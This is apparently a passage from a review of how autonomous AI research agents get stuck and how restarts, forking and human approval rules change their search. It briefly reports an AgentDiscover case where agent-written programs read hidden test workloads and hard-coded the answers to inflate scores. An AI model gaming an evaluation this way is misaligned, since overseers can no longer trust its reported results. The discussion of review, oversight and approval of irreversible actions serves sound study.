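- how evenly the edits spread over nine categories, such as architecture or data, using the same kind of entropy that tracked ideas across parallel agents
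- how closely the descriptions resemble published abstracts

On an instruction-following task, the text measure stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, while the effective number of categories fell from 5.8 to 3.3 between iterations 30 and 300. Across all four tasks, the number of description clusters fell by 50 to 70% over 500 iterations. The researchers call this algorithmic mode collapse. On a pretraining task, by iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. These changes were often trivial, such as a warm-up of 220 steps instead of 200. A program that inspected the code directly, without a language model, measured the share of such edits late in the run at 71%.

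### Useful and harmful convergence

A search should narrow if it has found the best approach. Ran and colleagues included two tasks where narrowing did no harm. One was a network of 62 nodes, small enough to test every possible choice. Searches concentrated on a few nodes, but their average errors were within about 5% of the best possible. The other was a simple kernel called RMSNorm. Of 25 runs, 24 ended with at most two effective approaches, and all 25 produced kernels more than twice as fast as the expert's. These cases differ from the harmful ones in the size of the gap between the search's result and a good reference solution.

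He and colleagues instead ask whether gains carry over to tests the agent didn't optimize. On the pretraining task, the loss that guided the agent fell by 0.142, while the loss on separate audit data fell by 0.058, so 41% of the gain carried over. Across the four tasks, this share ranged from 38% to 49%, and from 35% to 46% on a further set of tests that no part of the system ever used.

A low ratio could mean only that the audit measures something else. To check, the researchers tested 12 changes already known to be useful, and on average 93% of the gain carried over to the audit. For eight changes designed to help only the agent's own score, the average was 11%. This supports the measure, although only the pretraining task had both kinds of control. The researchers also report that the gap between the agent's gain on its own score and its gain on the audit widened during a run. This is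 weaker evidence, because an audit that always registered half of every gain would also produce a widening gap. A falling ratio is stronger evidence, and in the single run extended to 1,000 iterations the ratio was 31%, compared with 46% after 300 iterations in the main experiments.

Narrowing and poor transfer are partly separate problems. When He and colleagues only reversed changes after a bad audit, the average ratio rose from 44% to 67%, while the decline in clusters shrank only from 68% to 55%. An agent can also make real gains that transfer perfectly and still be on a low peak. An audit won't show that the peak is low, but a reference solution or an independent run might.

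### Warning signs

Each sign in this table could have an innocent explanation, so an overseer should run the corresponding check before redirecting the agent. The checks combine methods from these studies with inferences from them, and nobody has tested the table as a whole.

| Sign | Measure | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes succeed | Share accepted in the last 30 experiments, compared with earlier | The design is good, so improvements are rare | Try ten changes of a different kind and see whether more of them succeed |
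| A long plateau | Share of the budget left after the last gain that survived a repeat | The search is near the best possible result | Compare with a published solution or a run from a different start |
| Varied code, repeated ideas | Effective number of idea types, beside the difference in text | This type of idea really is the best | Have someone label edits without seeing scores, then test the best design of another type |
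| Gains that don't transfer | Audited gain divided by the gain in the agent's score | The audit tests a different ability | Apply a change known to be useful and see whether it raises both scores |
| New ideas dropped after one attempt | Number of experiments per new idea | The ideas were bad | Give a few rejected ideas about ten tuning experiments each |
| Announced changes of direction that don't happen | Share of announcements followed by a different type of edit within three experiments | The agent is finishing a useful comparison | Ask for the new experiment next and see whether it differs in kind |
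| Fixed rules in the notes | Number of rules with no experiment behind them | The rule records a real finding | Run one experiment that breaks the rule, and repeat it if the result is close |
| Old settings under new conditions | Settings unchanged since the data, model size or training time changed | They are still the best settings | Retest the few that mattered most before the change |

A short stretch of a log gives noisy measurements, but a window of 20 accepted edits can take too long to fill. Karpathy's agent took about 700 experiments to accept that many. In a run like that, it is better to label the proposals, including rejected ones. Hogan and colleagues suggest a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments, based on their experience with these runs rather than a comparison of intervals.

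## Getting a stuck agent to search elsewhere

Two experiments found little benefit from telling an agent to try something different, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists periodic prompts for a "bold hypothesis" among the usual countermeasures for a stuck agent. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent that was improving a wildfire model to draw on mechanisms from other fields. It combined mechanisms earlier than before, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its final results were no better. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) repeatedly started four copies of an agent from the same files and told two of them to choose a fundamentally different approach. One of those two did best in 46% of 178 rounds, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

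Other remedies change the search itself by altering its starting point, its rule for accepting a design, the agent's memory, the available moves or the goal.

### Five ways off a local peak

In the three-choice landscape used earlier, a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at 100, where the value is 0.60. The best configuration, 111, has a value of 0.80.

If a stuck agent restarts from a random configuration, steepest ascent reaches 111 three times in four, so one restart will usually be enough. But a restart discards the work so far, and dividing a fixed budget among several runs makes each one shorter. If one long run has a 30% chance of finding the best region, four runs of a quarter the length do better only if each has a chance above 8.5%. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared ways of dividing a budget between more runs and longer ones, and found that on some tasks the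 best search method changed as the budget grew. A restart policy that works for 100 experiments may therefore be wrong for 1,000.

Simulated annealing changes the acceptance rule. The search always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a loss of size d with probability

exp(−d/T).

The search gradually lowers T, called the temperature, until it accepts almost no losses. With T at 0.05 and randomly chosen neighbours, the search leaves 100 on about 20% of trials but leaves 111 on only 0.7%, because the drops around 111 are larger. This method uses up experiments on worse designs. The overseer also has to choose a temperature that suits the typical differences between scores, which may be unknown at the start.

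Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested a simpler way of tolerating losses. Their search built on the best program so far 80% of the time and on a random earlier program 20% of the time. This method had the best overall record of the 30 they compared, but its advantage over a purely greedy search could have been due to chance once they corrected for the number of methods.

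Clearing the agent's memory leaves the search at 100 but changes which moves the agent proposes next. A language model bases its proposals on the conversation so far, and a stuck agent's conversation contains many reasons for the current design. But a fresh agent has to spend time and money finding out what its predecessor did, and it may repeat failed ideas if nobody recorded them.

Giving a search new moves can put a better point within one step of a local peak, so that it is no longer a peak. If the search can change two choices at once, for example, it can go from 100 to 111 in a single step. For a research agent, the new move could be a tool, an adjustable setting or access to published papers. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent began to improve again after it gained access to papers. Adding moves also makes testing take longer, since there are far more pairs of changes than single changes.

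Novelty search ignores the score for a while and favours designs that differ from everything already tried. Suppose a search has tested configuration 100 and its three neighbours. Of the four remaining configurations, 011 is two changes away from the nearest one tested, and the others are one change away. Novelty search therefore picks 011, although its value of 0.58 is below the current 0.60, and ordinary local search then leads to 111. In a large space, however, most unusual designs are bad, and the result depends on the chosen measure of difference.

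A common compromise, MAP-Elites, sorts designs into categories and keeps the best in each. OpenEvolve combines MAP-Elites with several other mechanisms, and its complete versions did worst overall in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. That is evidence against adding all of these mechanisms by default, but the comparison didn't test novelty search on its own.

### Fork-and-flush

Cai and colleagues' method restarts an agent in parallel runs, clearing its memory but keeping the files it has produced. They developed it after giving eight identical agents the same programming-contest problem. The agents plateaued at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps remained after considerable further computing.

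To see whether the runs were pursuing different ideas, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe what each submitted program did and judge which descriptions were most alike. They turned these judgements into a two-dimensional map, on which the programs formed five clusters, and each run mostly stayed within one. They call these clusters idea basins. The term is an analogy, since a cluster on the map doesn't prove that worse designs surround it. Across five tasks, such maps predicted 85% of the judgements that the researchers had held back, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each program came from.

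#### The algorithm

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces. Each gets about 6% of the total budget.
2. The agent with the highest score continues alone until total spending reaches 33% of the budget.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of its files but none of its conversation. Each gets another 6% of the budget.
4. The best of the four continues alone, and the other three stop.
5. At 66% of the budget, steps 3 and 4 repeat. The last leader uses whatever remains.

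Under this schedule, the nine discarded branches use about 54% of the budget, leaving 46% for the surviving line of work. The method is therefore worthwhile only if choosing among branches helps more than giving one agent over twice as long.

#### Results on 13 tasks

The researchers compared fork-and-flush with a single uninterrupted run and with the best of four independent runs, each of which had a quarter of the budget. Total budgets ranged from about $60 to $1,000 in model use. These are the average scores, with higher being better:

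| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing polyominoes (shapes made of squares) | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 9.66 | 9.91 | 10.33 |
| Contest problem AHC014 | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
| Contest problem p150 | 123.47 | 123.47 | 129.74 |
| Contest problem p171 (the eight-agent example) | 84.26 | 88.88 | 92.79 |
| Packing spheres in a cube | 43.87 | 43.76 | 44.94 |
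| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Breaking encryption (cases solved out of 200) | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| Arranging tables so a language model can reuse earlier work | 26.90 | 26.93 | 27.04 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements at the lowest cost | 24.60 | 26.23 | 49.52 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 64.62 | 76.45 | 85.85 |
| Speeding up code for a simulated processor | 120.36 | 122.50 | 135.23 |
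| Training a small, accurate image classifier | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

To combine the tasks, Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, against 0.47 for a single run and 0.54 for the best of four. This scale gives every task equal weight, even when its raw scores differ little. Fork-and-flush roughly doubled the single-run score on AHC014 and the ordering task, but raised it by only 0.3% on the relay stations.

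On encryption, even the best fork-and-flush run solved only 153 cases, fewer than the single-run average. Forking without clearing the conversation averaged 147.0 cases, and clearing without forking averaged 148.4, so both parts of the method seem to have hurt. Perhaps progress on this task comes from steadily working through more cases, and a fresh agent loses useful knowledge of the ones already attempted.

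#### Forking and clearing separately

On the 11 less expensive tasks, the researchers also tested each part of the method alone:

| | Keep the conversation | Clear the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches | 0.57 | 0.71 |

On average, clearing alone added 0.10, forking alone added 0.12, and the two together added 0.26, but the effects varied widely between tasks. On AHC014, neither part made much difference alone, but together they more than doubled the score. On p150, clearing alone did best, scoring 160.8 compared with 129.7 for the full method. With only about five runs per method on each task, some of these differences may be due to luck.

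One run on the polyomino task suggests why the branches matter. Three of the four fresh agents stayed close to the design they had inherited. The fourth jumped, in a single step, 43 times the usual distance between submissions, and its line of work finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. On a map drawn a second way, the jump was 10 times the usual distance, still larger than any jump in the single runs. Clearing just one agent's memory might well have produced another agent that stayed close to the same design.

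The selection rule still favours quick results. A branch that starts a new approach has 6% of the budget to beat the inherited design and the three other branches, which may be refining that design. Fork-and-flush will therefore miss some of the same approaches that a greedy agent misses because they are slow to show results.

Forking also helps only when the branches turn out differently. Cai and colleagues tested three smaller language models on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Runs of the same model differed most when the model improved on random guessing by about half as much as a standard solver did. They hardly differed when the puzzle was very easy or far too hard. An overseer can check for this by starting a few short runs. If they all end with similar designs and scores, forking gives the overseer little to choose from.

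#### Why the schedule is fixed

It would seem natural to intervene when progress stops. Cai and colleagues tried this first, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before the plateau detector triggered. They give three reasons:

- The cost of a step varied up to sixfold between runs of the same task, so no single spending threshold suited all of them.
- Tiny improvements kept resetting the clock, even when the agent was only polishing one idea.
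- A window long enough to ignore noise, such as 20% of the budget, delayed the first intervention too much.

A schedule guarantees that the intervention happens, which may matter more than its exact timing. In development runs on six tasks, intervening at 33% and 66% did better on four, and intervening once at 50% did better on the other two. Both schedules beat a single run on all six tasks, although some of the averages came from only one or two runs.

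This is evidence against only one kind of plateau detector. FML-bench's AdaptiveSearch, for example, treats a small gain over 50 experiments as a stall, so tiny improvements cannot postpone the switch indefinitely.

### Revising the search space after a stall

Fresh agents may still adjust the same few settings. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, gave their system a way to change what it searches over. They tested it on Karpathy's five-minute training task, among others:

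1. A language model reads the training code and identifies settings to vary, such as the network's width.
2. A statistical model uses past experiments to predict the score of each new combination and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. The system tests a combination that offers a good chance of beating the current best. An uncertain prediction can make a combination more attractive.
4. When progress stalls, the language model adds settings or redefines existing ones, and the search continues in the new space.

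The statistical model has little data on a newly added setting, so its predictions for that setting are uncertain, and that uncertainty favors trying it. A keep-or-discard loop has no such mechanism. The model also learns from failed experiments, which Karpathy's loop records but does not build on.

Karpathy's original loop and Yu and colleagues' system both started at 1.0069 bits per byte. The original loop plateaued at 0.9767 after about 255 experiments, while Yu and colleagues' system reached 0.9342, an improvement 2.4 times as large. Its largest single gain came from adding a memory for short sequences of text, which tuning the original settings could not have produced. Another gain came from making the network narrower, so that it could complete more training steps in five minutes.

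When the researchers fixed the list of settings at the start, the search levelled off at a worse score. This is the most direct evidence that revising the list during the search helps, because any difference in results between the system and Karpathy's loop could also come from the system's statistical model.

Language models can also revise the search space without that model. In another test, an agent periodically reviewed its own log and planned the next phase. It first enlarged the network, then invented a lightweight form of memory, then shrank the network to leave more time for training. Each change of direction brought a large gain. But the last 500 or so of its 875 experiments were mostly small refinements, and it finished with a score of about 0.956. Yu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the agent having no estimate of where improvement was likely. That is plausible, but this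 agent also started from a worse score and worked under different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Each added setting makes the search space larger, and a statistical model with few experiments per setting will make poor predictions. So when adding new settings, it makes sense to remove old ones that have shown no effect.

### Letting the agent run its own search

In both systems, the researchers decided beforehand how the search would respond to a plateau. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of that decision to the agent. The agent chooses which past results to read, runs its own tests and decides what to submit for scoring. When it concludes that it has stalled, it writes down what it learned and ends the session. A new agent then starts with an empty conversation and a database of every earlier attempt.

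The agents used the database in ways that a fixed rule might not. Their most common query listed each idea with its number of attempts and best score, which can reveal promising ideas that have been tried only once. In a task about routing data between cloud services, one family of methods held all the top places, so an agent searched for the best result outside that family. Another agent searched past notes for algorithms that were recommended in several sessions but never tried.

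AgentDiscover beat the other systems on most of the researchers' tasks and tied on the rest. On a processor-efficiency task, its code ran in 960 cycles, while the best competing system's code took 1,098 for the same spending. In a second run, the figures were 1,010 and 1,139.

These results do not show that the agent is better than a schedule at timing its own resets. The system also limits each session to between 5 and 25 submissions, depending on the task. After each submission, a server returns the score, the distance to a target and a reminder to change ideas if progress has stopped. From the fifth submission on, it also warns the agent when a new session would be cheaper.

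Across all the experiments, a reset after more than five submissions without progress raised both the chance of an improvement and its size. But the resets weren't random, so the searches that were reset may have differed from the others. Resets also cost money. In eight sessions the researchers examined, a new agent made an average of 28 model calls, costing about $4, before its first submission. Storing the same history in ordinary files raised the number of calls by about 40%.

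A second agent also helped by reviewing finished sessions and writing advice for the next one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied searches at 15 points and continued each with and without advice. With advice, the next agent beat the previous best within two submissions in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without it. The adviser (Claude Opus 4.6) was a stronger model than the searcher (Claude Haiku 4.5), so an adviser no stronger than the searcher might help less.

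### Schedules or the agent's own judgement

Agents do not reliably recognize when to start again, even when they have plenty of evidence that their approach is failing and the resources to try another. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. AI reviewers rejected every draft over dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

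AgentDiscover's agents worked on problems with a numerical score and saw their distance from a target after every submission. An agent's own judgement is probably more useful on problems like these than on an open-ended question, where it must first decide what counts as progress.

An agent may also stop before it needs a new direction. Srinivasan and Paragiri therefore ran a separate program that could reopen a search after the agent had declared it finished. In one run, the program made the agent try more combinations, but the final answer was still the original model. Extra searching may not find a better result, but it makes a negative result more informative.

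Gupta and colleagues tested a fixed schedule that used scores to allocate the remaining budget. Their best version started 12 runs with various search methods, then kept five after a quarter of the normal length, two after half and one after three quarters. This used the same compute as five complete runs. By resampling stored results, they estimated that this version would score 85.75% on average, compared with 84.54% for five complete runs with various methods. The gain is modest, and they tested only three mathematical problems and four open-weight models. Scores were a much weaker guide at 10% of a run than at 50%, which is a reason not to discard branches very early.

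None of these studies compared scheduled resets with resets chosen by the agent in an otherwise identical system. For now, it is reasonable to schedule a minimum number of fresh starts, let the agent request more, and let it choose what to try after each one. The schedule ensures that the agent starts over even if it never asks to, and requests let it respond to an early stall. The encryption task is a reason to keep one uninterrupted run as well, if the budget allows.

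### What can run without a person

Restarting, accepting temporary losses, clearing the conversation and forking can all run automatically. They require a trustworthy score, saved copies of earlier designs and a spending limit, which a person can set beforehand. A program can also run novelty search, but a person should check how it measures difference, or the agent may satisfy the measure with superficial changes.

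A system can add moves automatically as long as they stay within the agent's existing permissions. Yu and colleagues' system, for example, could add a setting to code it was already allowed to edit. Access to private data, the internet or more computing power needs a person's approval, because it changes what the agent can affect outside the search. A lasting change to the score also needs approval, because it changes the project's goal.

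Human review of scores that seem too good is especially important after one of these remedies, because the agent's new solutions may exploit a flaw in the test. In one AgentDiscover task, programs had to balance workloads they were not supposed to see in advance. Some programs printed the hidden workloads, and later ones contained the answers. This raised the score from 0.153, the best score without cheating, to 0.201 until Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed the flaw.

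## What approvals and vetoes do to a search

An overseer who approves some of an agent's steps and blocks others becomes part of the search. Each kind of control changes a different part of it:

| What the overseer controls | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The brief and the score | The landscape | A limit on model size removes all larger models |
| Starting directions | The start, and so which peaks are within reach | Each of nine agents begins in a different area |
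| Approval of proposals | The moves | A reviewer turns down every new optimizer |
| Approval of results | The acceptance rule | A change enters the main code only if the score rose |
| Spending, access and publication | Mostly things outside the search | The agent may not post its results online |
| Stopping | The length of the search | The overseer ends a run after 53 failures in a row |

An agent that is banned from publishing can still reach every design, so the ban barely affects what it finds. Limits on spending and access affect its findings more. A small budget rules out expensive experiments, and access to published papers gave Safdar and Saadeldin's agent new moves.

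Reviewers know less when they judge a proposal than when they judge results, because the proposal has no score yet. They are also prone to the hot stove effect, because when they wrongly refuse a proposal, nobody runs the experiment that would have shown that the refusal was wrong.

Vetoes can also create new places to get stuck. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, call a configuration that an organization will not leave a sticking point. The organization may have no better ideas, or someone whose consent it needs may refuse the ones it has. In the three-choice landscape, steepest ascent from 110 leads to the best configuration, 111. If a reviewer forbids changes to the third choice, the same search leads to the lower peak at 100.

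### A reviewer who approves only improvements

If a reviewer has to approve every change to the main code, and approves only changes that raised the score, the project becomes hill climbing, whatever search method the agent uses. An agent using simulated annealing, for example, will sometimes accept a change that lowers the score, but the reviewer will refuse it. A long jump gets through only if it scores higher on its first test. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, and the reviewer may not notice that together they amount to a search method.

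The reviewer could instead approve a bounded excursion. The agent saves its best design, then gets perhaps 20 experiments to try a new approach and may accept lower-scoring designs along the way. At the end, the reviewer remeasures the best design from the excursion and compares it with the saved one. An excursion from 100 through 110 to 111 would pass, even though 110 scores lower than 100.

Baumann and Siggelkow (2015), in *Dealing with Complexity*, simulated a related contrast. A team designs a product by making eight yes-or-no choices, each of which affects the value of all the others. The team changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements, but what counts as an improvement depends on the team:

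1. An integrated team considers all eight choices from the start and judges every change by the performance of the whole product.
2. An incremental team starts with only some of the choices. It judges each change by what those choices contribute and ignores the effect on the rest.
3. When the incremental team can find no more improvements, it adds further choices. Once it has all eight, it also judges changes by the whole product.

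These are averages over 10,000 landscapes, with performance given as a fraction of the highest peak:

| How the team took on the eight choices | Final performance | Reached the highest peak | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 0.860 | 5.35% | 13.4 |
| Four, then four | 0.864 | 5.92% | 18.7 |
| Three one at a time, then five | 0.864 | 5.74% | 22.3 |
| Five, then three one at a time | 0.875 | 6.65% | 36.4 |
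| One at a time throughout | 0.876 | 6.96% | 50.7 |

An incremental team, which adds one choice at a time, sometimes accepts a change that helps its part but harms the whole, and this can move it off a low peak. Incremental teams were less than half as likely as integrated teams to finish on the lowest peak.

Two variations show that how the team judged changes mattered more than the order of work. A team that added choices one at a time but judged every change by the whole product lost its advantage. When a team instead judged each choice only by its own contribution throughout, it did far worse than the integrated team. An excursion likewise needs tolerance along the way and a strict comparison at the end.

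It also needs time. With ten periods and at most one test in each, the integrated team did best, at 0.845. With 18 or more periods, starting with seven choices and adding the eighth later did better, and with 50 or more, the best incremental pattern reached 0.877. An overseer should therefore approve excursions while enough of the budget remains to finish them.

The model contains no reviewer, so applying it to approvals is an inference. The gain was also small, at 0.016. It grew with the number of choices but shrank when there were fewer interactions or when teams could change two or three choices at once, as research agents often do. On the other hand, these teams could not go back to a saved design if the early changes turned out badly.

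When some choices influenced many others, teams did best by settling the influential ones first and the most dependent ones last. The opposite order did worse than integrated search. For example, a reviewer who approves several excursions in a row could have the agent settle the network's architecture before it tunes the learning rate.

### Loose control first, strict control later

Rivkin and Siggelkow found a similar advantage in changing who decides partway through the search. They simulated firms with eight interacting decisions for 200 periods on 1,000 landscapes. An integrated firm adopted only changes that helped the whole firm. A decentralized firm had two departments with four decisions each, and each department adopted any change that helped its own half. A third firm was decentralized for the first 50 periods and integrated for the rest.

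The integrated firm did better at first, because the decentralized firm's two departments kept undoing each other's progress. In the long run the decentralized firm overtook it, because it searched more widely and got stuck less easily. The firm that switched from decentralized to integrated did best, because it found a promising region before the switch and could then climb there and stay.

The switch didn't help every firm. When decisions did not interact, all three firms reached the same peak, and the decentralized firm got there sooner than the integrated one because its departments worked in parallel. When a firm started only a few changes away from the best configuration, staying integrated throughout worked better, since a period of wide search tended to move the firm away from that configuration. For research agents, this suggests loose approval when the problem is new and strict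 approval from the start when the agent is adapting a recipe that already works well.

Interactions also determine whether a reviewer has anything to coordinate. In another simulation, the eight decisions formed two independent groups of four. When each of two departments was responsible for one group, adding a chief executive above them made no difference to performance. When each department instead held half of each group, firms with a chief executive did better than when each department had its own group, and firms without one did worst. Changes in one department kept disturbing the other and prolonged the search, while the chief executive rejected combinations that harmed the firm.

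If two agents work on parts of a project that don't affect each other, a coordinating reviewer would add delay without improving the combined design. A reviewer may still help by catching bugs or unsafe actions, which the model leaves out.

### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer can choose only among the proposals that arrive. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006), in *When exploration backfires*, showed that more exploration at the bottom of a hierarchy can reduce exploration by the organization as a whole. The model has two departments with four decisions each and a chief executive. In each period:

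1. Each department head considers between one and four single changes to the department's current choices.
2. The head ranks these and the current choices by their value to the department, and sends the top two to the chief executive.
3. The chief executive compares every combination of the proposals and current choices, and adopts the one that is best for the firm.

As department heads considered more changes, the firm's average performance fell. Rivkin and Siggelkow explain why with an example in which a department's four choices are set to 0000. Changing either of the last two choices would help the department, and changing either of the first two would hurt it. A head who considers all four changes always sends up the two that help the department. The other two never reach the chief executive, even if one of them would be best for the firm.

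A department head who considers one random change per period has to send it to the chief executive, because the only other option is the current configuration. Over time, the chief executive sees all four changes. Firms with such heads adopted about twice as many different configurations over 200 periods as firms whose heads considered all four changes each period.

The effect disappeared when the departments did not interact or when heads had to forward everything they had considered. The decline was also not always steady, and in some settings a moderate amount of exploration by department heads was best. The two researchers describe an industrial computing company whose new product introductions rose by 150% after it made its departments cut their innovative projects by a third, though one case can't show that the cut caused the rise.

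A research agent could screen proposals in the same way. Suppose it drafts 20 ideas, ranks them by expected gain on the next test, and shows the reviewer the top two. Drafting 200 ideas might only give it more safe refinements to rank first. The reviewer would approve the better of two similar ideas and never learn that the agent had also drafted one with a different architecture.

Rivkin and Siggelkow discuss four remedies for firms, each with a drawback:

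- Reward department heads for the results of the whole firm. This weakens their incentive to do well in their own department, and they need to know more about the others.
- Require radically different proposals, especially after a rejection. This gives top managers more to read.
- Define an area in which departments may explore freely. Top managers then have to know which areas are promising.
- Remove the top reviewer. The search becomes wider, but nobody coordinates it.

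An easy version of the second remedy is to ask an agent for its top-ranked idea plus one drawn at random from those it rejected. The model's results suggest that this would show the reviewer a wider range of ideas, but they don't cover this exact rule.

A better agent may not need less review. Similarly, *Balancing Search and Stability* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2003) shows that capable subordinates do not always make oversight from the top less valuable. In its simulation, a hierarchy reviewed proposals, and this review was combined with different incentives, departments and patterns of interaction. When some features widened the search, others that kept good decisions in place usually became more valuable. A hierarchy could also lower long-term performance in some circumstances, so neither adding nor removing a reviewer is always right.

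### Reviewers who make mistakes

The chief executive in these models always recognizes the best combination, but real reviewers don't always do so. *Two Faces of Search* (Knudsen and Levinthal, 2007) separates generating alternatives from evaluating them. It argues that formal models of learning had largely ignored errors in evaluation, so its own model uses imperfect evaluators.

How much these errors matter depends on how an organization combines its reviewers. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it.

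Suppose each reviewer passes a good idea with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Three in series pass a good idea with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If any one approval is enough, a good idea fails only when all three reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. A bad one passes with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The last two columns show what happens to 100 ideas if five are good:

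| Rule | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Good approved, of 5 | Bad approved, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 19 |
| All three must approve | 73% | 0.8% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Two of three | 97% | 10% | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% | 5.0 | 46 |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from unanimous approval to two out of three lets through 1.2 more good ideas and 9.1 more bad ones. That is worthwhile if a good idea helps more than 7.5 times as much as a bad one hurts. In Karpathy's setup a bad idea wastes five minutes, so even a lenient rule may be too strict. If a bad idea could destroy data, unanimity makes more sense.

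Three reviewers offer this protection only if they make different mistakes, which is less likely when they are AIs built on the same language model.

A reviewer's errors can free a stuck search. An agent at 100 in the three-choice landscape will never leave if it proposes single changes to a reviewer who rejects every change for the worse. If it proposes changes at random to one of the fallible reviewers above, it first reaches 111 after an average of 19 proposals. The average falls to 11 when any one of three such reviewers can approve a change, and rises to 379 when all three must approve.

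But the same errors let the agent leave 111 again. Leaving takes an average of five proposals with one reviewer, two when any of three can approve, and 125 when all three must. An agent with lenient reviewers therefore needs a saved copy of its best design. Real reviewers probably notice large losses more often than small ones, which would help keep the search at 111, where every neighbour is much worse.

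#### How large an improvement to require

Caution about new designs can be rational when scores are noisy. Rasmusen (1992) showed that if a random innovation is on average worse than the status quo, a manager should reject any innovation that does not look substantially better. This threshold should be higher for more successful firms.

Suppose the current design is known to score 80. The true scores of new designs average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of a new design's true score is then

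70 + 0.735 × (reading − 70),

where 0.735 is 5²/(5² + 3²). This estimate exceeds 80 only if the reading is above 83.6. If the current design scores 85, the reading must be above 90.4, so the required margin rises from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

A reviewer who applies this margin to one reading will reject some real improvements. Averaging four readings reduces the margin for the first case to 0.9 points. When experiments require few resources, asking for repeats is therefore better than refusing.

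Organizations are often more cautious than noise can justify. Baumann and Martignoni (2011) point out that firms' procedures for assessing new ideas often undervalue them, and that decision makers tend to prefer the status quo. An overseer can look for this bias by letting the agent run a random sample of rejected proposals. If these proposals succeed about as often as the approved ones, the review isn't picking out the better ideas.

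### The cost of waiting

Even a reviewer who approves everything slows the search. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has 240 hours, each experiment takes 2.5 hours, and the agent sits idle for six hours while it waits for each approval. Without approvals, it completes 240/2.5 = 96 experiments. If every experiment needs approval, it completes 240/8.5, or about 28. If only every tenth experiment needs approval, ten experiments take 25 + 6 = 31 hours, and the agent completes about 77.

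What the lost experiments are worth depends on the search. The next table compares an agent that succeeds in a steady 5% of experiments with one that makes blind jumps, where a new best becomes rarer with every trial:

| Approval needed for | Experiments | Successes at a steady 5% | New bests from blind jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Every tenth | 77 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Every one | 28 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

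Waiting for approval reduces the steadily improving agent's successes by about 70%, but the blind searcher's by only about a quarter. Approvals therefore do the least harm when a run has stalled, which is also when a reviewer's suggestion of a new direction is most likely to help.

A selective reviewer can make up for some of the delay by rejecting bad ideas, provided the agent submits several at once. Take the reviewer who passes 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and assume that 5% of ideas are good. If the agent submits one at a time, it gets through about 36 proposals in 240 hours and has 1.6 successes. If it submits ten at a time and each batch takes six hours to review, it has 9.1 successes, nearly twice as many as without review.

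That result requires a very good reviewer and an agent that can write ten distinct proposals in almost no time. If the reviewer passes 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones, batches of ten produce 4.4 successes, slightly fewer than without review.

An excursion also needs only one approval. At these speeds, 20 experiments take 56 hours if they are approved together and 170 hours if each needs its own approval. The agent can lose even less time by working on something else while it waits, such as repeating measurements of its best designs.

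Some decisions are better left to the agent. *Hierarchical Structure and Search in Complex Organizations* (Mihm, Loch and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier findings that a central decision maker can speed up problem solving but may produce a worse solution. Mihm and colleagues concluded from their own simulations that organizations should delegate local choices to the lowest level. For a research agent, these might be settings such as the batch size, while a person decides on the general direction.

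### Actions that nobody can undo

Waiting six hours to review one reversible 2.5-hour experiment makes little sense if the only aim is to save time. A refusal saves at most 2.5 hours, but every proposal has to wait six, so review loses time even if every idea is bad and the reviewer catches them all.

The calculation is different for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent wants to delete a dataset that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild, and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful deletions. On average, review saves 800 hours multiplied by the probability that the deletion is harmful, so it is worth the six-hour wait if that probability exceeds 0.75%.

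Requiring two more approvals after the first raises the share of harmful deletions caught from 80% to 99.2%, and adds 12 hours if the reviewers read one after another. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds about 6%. If rebuilding would take 10,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. These figures exclude the value of useful deletions that reviewers would wrongly block.

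The same reasoning applies to publishing a dangerous result, releasing a model, sending messages to outsiders or spending a large part of the budget at once. Hours are a poor measure of some of these harms, especially harms to people outside the project. In such cases, an overseer may reasonably require approval even if the chance of harm is very small.

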